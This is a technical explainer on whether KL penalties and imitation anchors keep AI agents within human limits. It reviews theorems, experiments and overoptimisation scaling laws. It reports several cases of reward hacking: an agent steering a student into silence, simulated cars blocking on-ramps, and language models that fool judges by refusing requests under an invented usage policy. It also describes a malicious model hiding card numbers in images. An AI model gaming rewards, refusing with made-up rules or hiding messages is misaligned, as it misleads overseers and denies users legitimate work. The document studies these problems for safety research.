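4. This holds for every program, so when E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict a switch to maximising reward. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximiser gives it.

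Switching behaviour adds to the agent's divergence from the imitator only once, however long the agent continues afterwards. If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the switch adds at most 693 nats, which is less than 0.0007 nats per decision over a million decisions. The people in the records may never have behaved like this, and might never do so, but nothing in the records rules it out. A policy that earns close to the maximum reward would use every ability the agent has, in any combination.

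We can conclude less from the theorem when the total budget is small. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, which is probably too few to encode a program that searches for an optimal plan. The result is therefore a much greater concern for agents that run for a long time under a per-decision limit than for agents with a small total budget.

#### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of human data doesn't appear in the bound. Its only effect is that with more data, more simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest new event in the second month of life.

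They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented, and describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Some very large numbers have short descriptions. A program can describe the step 10^n by storing only n. If the records grow from a million steps to a billion, the next power of ten goes from 10^7 to 10^10, and its description gets about one bit longer. The agent's penalty rises by about 0.7 nats, whereas the same thousandfold increase in data added 6.9 nats in the earlier case of an action that never occurs in familiar situations.

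An agent that imitates people until an unprecedented event occurs may wait a long time, because the proof allows the simplest such event to be arbitrarily far in the future. But in practice, new events are common. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers who want to restrain an agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation. How far this applies to neural networks is less clear. The paper cites Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalise well because they roughly share the ideal Bayesian imitator's bias towards short programs. The theorem also shows only that there is a highly rewarding policy with a small penalty for departing from the imitator, and reinforcement learning might not find it.

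### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model agents described earlier, which have a total KL budget. The agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, writes the student's lines and also serves as the anchor. A classifier scores how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

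With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scores silence as neutral, at 0.5. Silence uses few tokens, so the agent could collect this reward many times in one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several empty lines, the anchor predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further divergence. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make sure the student stayed silent. The agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

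Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. Although this halved the average divergence allowed per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a total budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the first of the two.

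| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against the anchor | 11% | 4% |
| 10-nat agent against the anchor | 15% | 29% |
| 20-nat agent against the 10-nat agent | 18% | 14% |

The results come from three training runs with 20 nats and three with 10. A fourth 10-nat agent earned much less reward, and Cohen and colleagues discarded it because they judged it insufficiently optimised.

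Whether the agent exploited an error in the anchor depends on how often real teachers repeatedly say nothing. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a frequency of one in 22,000 conversations recorded for training. Cohen and colleagues find even that rate implausible for teachers, so they infer that the agent diverges from human behaviour by more than 10 nats. But they didn't measure the human rate, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent, which lowers its divergence. The anchor may also be partly right about its own data, because text on the web includes blank worksheets and dialogue templates, in which speakers' names follow each other with nothing in between. The designer wanted the anchor to learn how teachers talk, but in that case it has learned how people write transcripts.

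The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, with only a small penalty. It doesn't test the theorem, because no unprecedented event triggered the switch to silence. Cohen and colleagues also note that silence is simple in its own right, not because a short program can describe it as the best way to earn reward. They consider today's models and training methods too weak to show the full effect. The agent also became a worse teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent anchored to a human policy can still combine abilities in superhuman ways.

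### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the anchor with one that never gives an action more probability than people do. The design comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Like the Bayesian imitator, theirs keeps a weight for every model of the human demonstrator. It then works as follows:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
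2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

In the fast-and-accurate example, suppose the imitator has two models left and assigns them equal probability. In one model the traits are independent, and in the other nobody has both.

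| Behaviour | Independent traits | Never both | Average of the two | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and accurate | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Fast only | 9% | 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| Accurate only | 9% | 10% | 9.5% | 9% |
| Neither | 81% | 80% | 80.5% | 80% |
| Ask for help | | | | 2% |

An agent anchored to the average can always be fast and accurate at a KL divergence of ln 200, or 5.3 nats. An agent anchored to the pessimistic imitator can't do this at any finite KL divergence. As human data comes in, the imitator drops the wrong model and stops asking for help. With α = 0.001, that would take about 620 human episodes on average.

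#### Why the limit carries over to people

If the true human policy h is among the models that the imitator keeps, the lowest probability for each action can't be higher than the true one. Writing τ_α for the pessimistic imitator,

τ_α(a) ≤ h(a), so ln( π(a) / τ_α(a) ) ≥ ln( π(a) / h(a) )

Averaging over the agent's actions gives KL(π‖τ_α) ≥ KL(π‖h). An agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within that budget relative to people, and the designer no longer needs a triangle inequality. The agent also cannot do anything that people never do.

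The true policy stays among the models throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. In the example, w is 1/2 and α is 0.001, so the probability is at least 99.8%. If w were one in a million, α would have to be 10^(−8) to guarantee a probability of 99%. A smaller α makes the imitator keep more models, so it is safer but asks for help more often.

The guarantee is only as strong as it would be if the human policy were known exactly. Even then, a budget of 2 nats would let the agent show a combination of abilities that has a one-in-a-million probability under the human policy in 18% of its episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", so a designer who wants human-level behaviour would also need a tight budget or a limit on the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the human's.

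#### How often it asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking at each step, summed over all time, has a finite expected value. Requests therefore become rarer, but they may never stop. For example, if the probability of asking at step t falls as 1/√t, which the theorem allows, the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

A simulation illustrates the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the agent decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and feature, so there are 531,441 possible models. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the mix of recommendations is wrong. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run,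 or in roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit.

The imitator did much better here than its theorem guarantees. With the simulation's α of 10^(−14) and equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to restrict anything over 32,768 steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

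They also prove that events very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. That bound is weak too, because as an event's probability p under the demonstrator shrinks, the limit on its probability under the imitator falls only roughly as 1/ln(1/p)³.

#### Why nobody could build it

The theory requires the true human policy to be one of the models, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept is often unrealistic because any computational model of a person will be slightly wrong. The designer also has to estimate that policy's prior weight to choose α. No computer could come close to finding the lowest probability across every plausible program, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the pessimistic anchor and left a practical version as an open problem.

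Training several networks and taking the lowest of their probabilities is an obvious approximation. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks with the same design may make the same mistake. If they all treat speed and accuracy as independent, they all give the impossible combination a probability of 1%, so the lowest probability is also 1%.

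It also matters what the designer is pessimistic about. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes the earlier, reward-seeking agent that the imitator grew out of. That agent is pessimistic about how the world will respond to its actions. It also asks a human mentor for help less and less often, but its designers expect it to outperform the mentor significantly, because people often fail to exploit patterns that are 99% certain to be real. So although it may be safer than an ordinary maximiser, it isn't meant to stay at human level.

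### Consensus sampling

A later method comes close to a practical version, although its designers had another purpose. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, wanted to combine several models when some of them might be malicious, for example by hiding secret messages in images. Their program draws an output from one of k models at random and finds the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to

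(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the algorithm rejects an output, it tries again, and after R rejections it declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are or which outputs are harmful.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the program produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and otherwise declines. This is the pessimistic imitator's rule, applied to a fixed set of models. The program only needs to sample from the models and read their probabilities, so it can run on existing systems. If one of the models is an accurate copy of the human policy, the program is never more likely than the human to produce any given output.

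Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would produce an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never produced one. It declined to produce an image 37% of the time with R = 1 and never with R = 4. They describe this as a sanity check, because the malicious source was easy to catch when it gave its own images a probability of 1. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) continues this work with unsafe models that an adversary controls completely.

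The main obstacle for long texts is that even harmless language models seldom assign similar probabilities to the same answer. Suppose the lowest probabilities the models assign add up to 95% at each token. An agent that follows the pessimistic rule token by token would complete a 256-token answer without asking for help about twice in a million attempts. At 99.9% per token, it would do so 77% of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on yes-or-no decisions and on tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas. Games with a short list of legal moves may suit the method for the same reason, but a player in a real-time game can't stop to ask for help.

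## What happens when the agent reaches situations the human data did not cover?

In situations that no recorded person reached, an anchor's predictions are extrapolations, so staying close to the anchor no longer means staying close to human behaviour. The penalty may then force the agent to copy something nobody would do, or it may barely restrain the agent. Sometimes these situations arise from outside the agent, as with the unprecedented events in Cohen and colleagues' theorem or a Hanabi partner who plays unlike anyone in the records. An agent can also reach them through its own small deviations. If a simulated driver steers slightly further left than a person would, each action looks normal, but after a few seconds the car is somewhere the recordings don't cover.

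### How a clone's errors compound

Once a clone acts, its own actions help to determine which situations come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from its mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations people reach, and no step costs more than 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as a bound. Over T steps, the clone's expected cost exceeds the person's by at most

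T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can affect. With ε = 0.001 and T = 400, a clone whose mistakes did not affect later steps would average 0.4 mistakes per episode, while one that got every step wrong after its first mistake would average about 70.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is to run the clone, ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. If the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to T. A designer could improve an anchor in the same way, by asking people about the situations the agent reaches. But the agent keeps reaching new situations as it learns, and the self-play drivers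 described earlier went through about 63 years of driving.

#### When cloning avoids the problem

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning is often less fragile than the classical bound suggests. They analysed training that minimises cross-entropy, also called log loss, over whole demonstrations. This amounts to fitting the probability of the whole trajectory. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the argument runs as follows:

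1. Until the clone and the expert first disagree, they pass through the same situations. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting.
2. That chance depends only on situations the expert reaches, which the data cover.
3. An episode without a disagreement loses nothing, and any other loses at most R, the range of the total reward. The clone's average loss is therefore at most R times the chance of a disagreement.
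4. With log loss, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, however long the episodes are.

If the clone could have learned any of N policies, its expected loss is at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. If each of the T steps can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward R equals T, so this bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The result requires that the true policy is one of the N policies, and that N doesn't grow with the episode's length. Foster and colleagues met the first condition in their experiments by imitating neural networks with networks of the same design. Longer episodes did not make the clones worse at controlling a walking robot or playing an Atari game. They did make the clones worse at closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

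Human records are a harder case. No network matches a person's policy exactly, and depending on how the two differ, the loss may again grow with the episode's length. People also vary their actions in the same situation. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the error can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T².

If actions are continuous, as with steering angles, a clone almost never matches the expert exactly, so the two disagree in nearly every episode and the argument above fails. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the episode's length, even if the expert acts smoothly and disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert whose actions keep that system stable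 but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't reveal which system the clone is in. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but it would imitate the expert poorly.

The theorem covers clones that are smooth and deterministic, or that add the same random noise everywhere. In a simulation, Simchowitz and colleagues got much smaller errors from policies that predict several actions and carry them all out before the next observation. They also prove that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem. A follow-up, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), studies both remedies.

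Even where Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds, it covers only a clone acting alone. The clone seldom reaches unfamiliar situations, so large errors there hardly affect its average performance. An agent that seeks reward while using the clone as an anchor may reach them often.

### Overconfident anchors

For continuous actions, the anchor is often a network that predicts the mean and variance of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Ideally, the variance would be large in unfamiliar situations, where the data give little evidence of what the expert would do. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in a simulated task of opening a door with a robotic hand, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere.

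This matters because the KL penalty for a difference between the agent's mean action μ and the anchor's mean μ₀ is

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where σ₀² is the anchor's variance. If the means differ by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 nats at σ₀ = 0.5 and 50 nats at σ₀ = 0.05. An overconfident anchor therefore forces the agent to copy it most exactly where its predictions are least reliable. The agent may still be doing something no person would do, because the prediction it copies is a guess.

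Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a model that compares the current situation with the recorded ones and becomes less certain the more it differs from them. To isolate the effect of the variance, they gave several anchors the same mean predictions, which on their own opened the door about 80% of the time. Agents trained with variances from a Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those trained with variances from neural networks reached at most 20% and later got worse. Neither combining several networks nor keeping the variance above about 0.01 fixed this.

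The Gaussian process also needed little data. In a running task, an agent anchored to one demonstration did as well as an agent anchored to 15. But the time to evaluate the anchor grows with the square of the number of recorded decisions. With 15,000 decisions, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. Anchors for chess or Diplomacy learn from far more decisions than that.

The repair creates a different problem for a designer who wants human-level behaviour. A wide distribution penalises the agent very little, so the agent is least constrained where there are no human data. Rudner and colleagues wanted this because their agents were supposed to explore and outperform the demonstrations. But an agent that gets into an unfamiliar situation could use the same freedom to combine abilities in ways no person does.

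### Penalising the situations an agent reaches

Designers can instead penalise the agent for being in situations that people rarely reach, without having to predict what people would do there. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does this by comparing how often policies visit each pair of situation and action (their occupancy measures).

One of their examples shows why comparing actions alone can fail. A program monitors a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes and gives them insulin, but its reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. One trained policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, so the two were close when compared action by action. But the effect on the patient was large, with typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

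Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on the average divergence per action can't guarantee that an agent does at least as well as the base policy. Their proof uses a good state that the agent can leave but never return to. Suppose the base policy leaves it with probability 0.1% per step and the agent with probability 0.2%. The divergence is only 0.0004 nats per decision in that state, but over 1,000 steps the share of time spent in the bad state rises from 37% to 57%. Adding up the divergence over the episode gives 0.17 nats, which is easier to notice. The accuracy of that total depends on the base policy's predictions in every situation the agent reaches. Comparing how often the agent and the base policy visit each state requires only a record of where the base policy goes.

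#### The guarantee

Their guarantee concerns a reward that is a reasonable stand-in for the true one. They call it a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. An agent "hacks" the proxy if optimising it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. For any policy that visits only pairs of situation and action that the base policy also visits,

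true gain ≥ (1/r) ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) )

Each gain is relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

If r is 0.8 and an agent raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations at a divergence of 1, its true gain is at least 0.25. If the same proxy gain takes a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.5, so the agent may be doing worse than the base policy. The bound can also be too cautious. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

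The program can't compute the divergence directly, so it trains a classifier to tell the agent's situations and actions from the base policy's. It uses the classifier's output to estimate the ratio of how often the agent produces a given situation and action to how often the base policy does, and lowers the agent's reward where that ratio is high. Since the classifier needs only samples, recorded human episodes could replace the base policy.

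#### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, so higher is better.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
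| Glucose (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | Comes from a small, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering robot | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. Penalising actions prevented most of the damage but barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose environments, while penalising occupancy improved on it in every environment. For the chatbot, the two comparisons are equivalent because the program treats each answer as a single action, so the small difference in that row comes from using chi-squared instead of KL.

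These results are for the best of several penalty weights, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

The method limits how unusual an agent's situations can be, but not how capable the agent is. The base policy for traffic imitates a common model of human driving, and the penalised agent halved its losses. A chi-squared penalty discourages rare situations. At a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the base policy, an agent can spend at most about 0.1% of its time in situations that take up a millionth of the base policy's time.

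An occupancy measure also doesn't record which situations occur in the same episode. In the earlier example, 100 players each had a distinctive opening and middle game, and the positions didn't show who was playing. Suppose that in each game an agent plays the opening of a randomly chosen player, then chooses a player at random again for the middle game. It visits every position exactly as often as the players do, so the divergence is zero, even though nearly every game combines an opening and a middle game that no single player would combine.

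### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can also fail to separate the improvement a designer wants from an exploit. The test in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, which often found no weight that ranked the intended policy above both a safe policy and a hacking one, comes down to two conditions:

- The intended policy beats the safe one only if λ is *below* its extra reward divided by its divergence from the safe policy.
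- It beats the hacking policy only if λ is *above* the further reward from hacking divided by the further divergence.

Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 10, the intended policy earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 3. The intended policy beats the safe one only if the weight λ is below 2, and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 6, so no λ works. If the hacking policy were at a divergence of 6, any λ between 1.5 and 2 would work. If the hacking policy earns more than the intended policy and is no further from the safe one, no λ works.

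In one of the four test worlds, a switch makes harmful rocks give ten times as much reward as diamonds, and none of the ten runs had a suitable weight for either type of agent. Every run had a suitable weight in just one world, for one type of agent. That world contains a shortcut that goes unpunished when a supervisor is absent.

The test compared three finished policies and did not train any agent with the penalty. Such training might produce a fourth policy that outperforms the safe one without hacking. The conflict also arises only if the designer wants to improve on the safe policy. A designer who is content with the anchor's level can raise λ.

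### Training a classifier to recognise people

Christiano proposed making imitation of people the agent's only goal. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person and an agent both carry out a task, and a classifier guesses which of them produced each result. The agent is rewarded only for passing as the person, not for doing the task well, so it has no incentive to find an exploit.

A classifier given a full trajectory can test traits jointly. In the fast-and-accurate example, people and the agent were each fast in 10% of episodes and accurate in 10%, but the agent was always fast and accurate in the same episodes. A classifier given only speed or only accuracy can do no better than chance. One given both can identify every fast and accurate episode as the agent's, and the best such classifier is right 60% of the time.

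The classifier also has an advantage over a cloned anchor in unfamiliar situations. A clone trains only on human records, whereas half of the classifier's training data comes from the agent's own episodes. If the agent starts going where no person goes, the classifier receives examples of that behaviour, labelled as the agent's.

#### A classifier weaker than the agent

How well the test works depends on the classifier. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which Arbital compares with Christiano's scheme, uses a linear classifier, which adds up a weighted score for each feature. If the features are speed and accuracy, the classifier cannot distinguish the agent from people in the fast-and-accurate example, because both have the same average speed and the same average accuracy. The test then limits each trait separately, unless the designer thinks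 to add "fast and accurate" as a feature.

A more flexible classifier can still miss subtle differences, and training pushes the agent toward whatever the classifier misses. Christiano notes that experiments with similar pairs of networks show that the two need to be roughly equal in ability. The classifier also has to train on all the agent's past strategies. If it trains only on the current one, the agent can return to an old strategy that the classifier no longer recognises.

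The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor measure of success here. If an agent behaves exactly like a person in 99% of episodes and shows an impossible combination in the rest, even the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. A designer would have to look at the episodes that the classifier confidently attributes to the agent.

#### An agent that can't do what people do

The scheme can also fail because the agent is worse than people at something. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail exactly as the person does. The person never succeeds that slowly, so any success distinguishes the robot from the person, and the robot's closest imitation is to fail every time. Always failing gives a KL divergence from the person's behaviour of ln(1/0.05),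 or 3.0 nats, while any chance of a slow success makes it infinite.

In a video game, a person might collect a star that the agent can't reach. The classifier may then learn that anyone who collects a star is human. Arbital points out that an agent trained to satisfy this rule may score very few points, even if it could match human scores in other ways.

Christiano proposes that the person meet the agent halfway. The person still has to complete the task, but tries to act so much like the agent that the classifier can't tell them apart, for example by leaving the stars alone. The classifier then trains again and has to find another difference. If this works, the agent learns to do the task in a way that both can manage. There may be no such way, for example if the task requires moving and the person can only walk while the agent can only crawl.

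A person may also find it hard to act like a machine, so Christiano suggests giving them AI assistants. The person might give a program instructions such as "move to point X". Christiano expects that people with such help could perform far beyond human level, which helps if the aim is a capable and safe system. But an agent that imitates these people perfectly would no longer be limited to what people can do unaided.

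## Does a KL penalty keep language models within human limits?

A KL penalty doesn't keep language models within human limits at the strengths that published training recipes use. Researchers added it to keep a model's text coherent and its reward reliable, and some recipes for training models to reason now leave it out. The model that the penalty uses as an anchor is also a less faithful copy of human behaviour in language than in chess or driving.

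### Is a pretrained model a human policy?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, treat the result as a policy. If τ(xy) is the probability of prompt x followed by answer y, the policy for answering x is

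τ(y|x) = τ(xy) / τ(x)

The model imitates everyone who wrote its training text, so it is an anchor pooled from a vast number of people. A prompt may narrow the pool to a group such as lawyers, but seldom to one person.

The text also leaves out how people produced it. A proof that took a mathematician three years may appear in the training data as ten finished pages, without the discarded drafts or the conversations. A model that wrote those pages in a minute, from the first word to the last, would match the data perfectly, although no mathematician works that way. Sometimes a model cannot do what the author did. If an author reports a temperature read from a thermometer, a model without one can only make up a plausible figure.

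Some of the training text is machine-generated, because web pages now include text from language models and developers also generate text specifically for training. A model that learns from this text partly imitates machines, as a chess model does when it is trained on games played by bots.

In practice, the anchor is often a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) started from models fine-tuned on human-written answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The divergence from such an anchor doesn't measure how far earlier training had moved the anchor from human text. Even Ziegler and colleagues lowered their anchor's temperature, to 0.7 in some tasks, because this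 improved the samples, but it also made the anchor less varied than the text it had learned from.

### Why researchers added the penalty

In training from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning raises the reward model's score r. Ziegler and colleagues gave each answer the reward

r(x, y) − λ ln( π(y|x) / τ(y|x) )

The second term averages to λ KL(π‖τ) over the agent's answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the penalty at every token and the reward model's score only at the end.

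Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety and to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable. In some tasks the penalty was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style of a passage and the penalty kept the passage coherent and on topic. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the objective as Bayesian inference, in which the anchor is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence and the best policy is the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy could give the same top-scoring answer every time.

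Training runs with the same λ sometimes ended at quite different distances from the anchor, so for some experiments the researchers had the program adjust λ by up to 2% at a time to reach a target divergence. One target was 8 nats for a continuation of 24 tokens, which is enough for a model to always write something that the anchor writes once in 3,000 continuations.

Despite the penalty, the models still beat people on the measure used in training. Raters preferred the models' summaries of news articles and forum posts to reference summaries written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the original text. The models mostly copied whole sentences, which is an easy way to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting simple rules the raters relied on.

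### How quality changes with distance from the anchor

A reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model that raises its score far enough may start to exploit its errors. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, a large reward model took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from most of these labels, and the researchers then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The large model's score counted as the true, or "gold", quality. Writing d for the square root of KL(π‖τ), the gold score rose above its starting value by

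- d (α − β d) with best-of-n sampling
- d (α − β ln d) with reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. In both cases, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the score being optimised continues to rise. Under these formulas, the whole gain is gone at 4 times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-n and at 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict those for n up to 60,000.

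Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a model reached after moving a given distance, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did let the model reach a higher flawed score at the same distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but they used no penalty in their other experiments.

Past the peak in quality, a model's answers get worse while it continues to move away from the anchor, so the decline doesn't bring it back to human behaviour. Similarly, the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment behaved less like a human and became less useful.

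#### How much a model can gain

Aouad and colleagues calculate how much a model can gain with a KL budget of K nats and a reward learned from M comparisons. If the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K reflects what it takes to shift a normal distribution: raising its average by g standard deviations requires at least g²/2 nats. With 8 nats and a perfect reward, a model's average answer could be four standard deviations above the anchor's, a level that the anchor itself reaches about once in 30,000 answers. A modest budget can therefore allow far better answers than the anchor usually gives.

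The limit from M exists because the comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. This limit rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. A KL budget much above ln(pM) mainly gives the model more room to exploit errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues again used a large reward model in place of people and found the highest gold score that each smaller reward model could produce. They tried best-of-n and a more flexible method that reweights sampled answers using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With both methods, the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, although for the smallest reward model ln M itself fitted almost as well. Both methods choose among 8,192 sampled answers per prompt instead of training the language model,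 so the divergence can't exceed about 9 nats. The results may therefore not carry over to training that finds answers the anchor would almost never give.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, true reward changes direction at most once as n increases, so it may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n exploits reward errors when n is large, and that even with an ideal n, its performance depends on how well the anchor covers good answers.

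The optimisation method matters as well as the distance from the anchor. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case where the score is too high for two rare, poor outputs. Under flexible optimisation, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty tried. Under best-of-n, it reaches 0.68, then falls toward 0.10. In another example, the score is too high for one of three equally likely outputs. A policy 0.28 nats from the anchor produces that output 15% of the time, while a policy 0.013 nats away produces it 40% of the time.

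#### Recent training runs

Quality can also decline under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model and builds the KL penalty into its loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits such methods. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used DPO to train story-writing models, with other language models as judges. In one run, the story-writing model's gold rating peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. By then, a story-writing model trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached 542.

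Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models with small judges that had learned from a larger "gold" judge. By default they used no KL penalty, because they had not seen it improve performance. Some of the resulting models learned to fool even the gold judge by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. With this trick, a small model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by another language model. A very high score from an automated judge is therefore weak evidence of superhuman ability.

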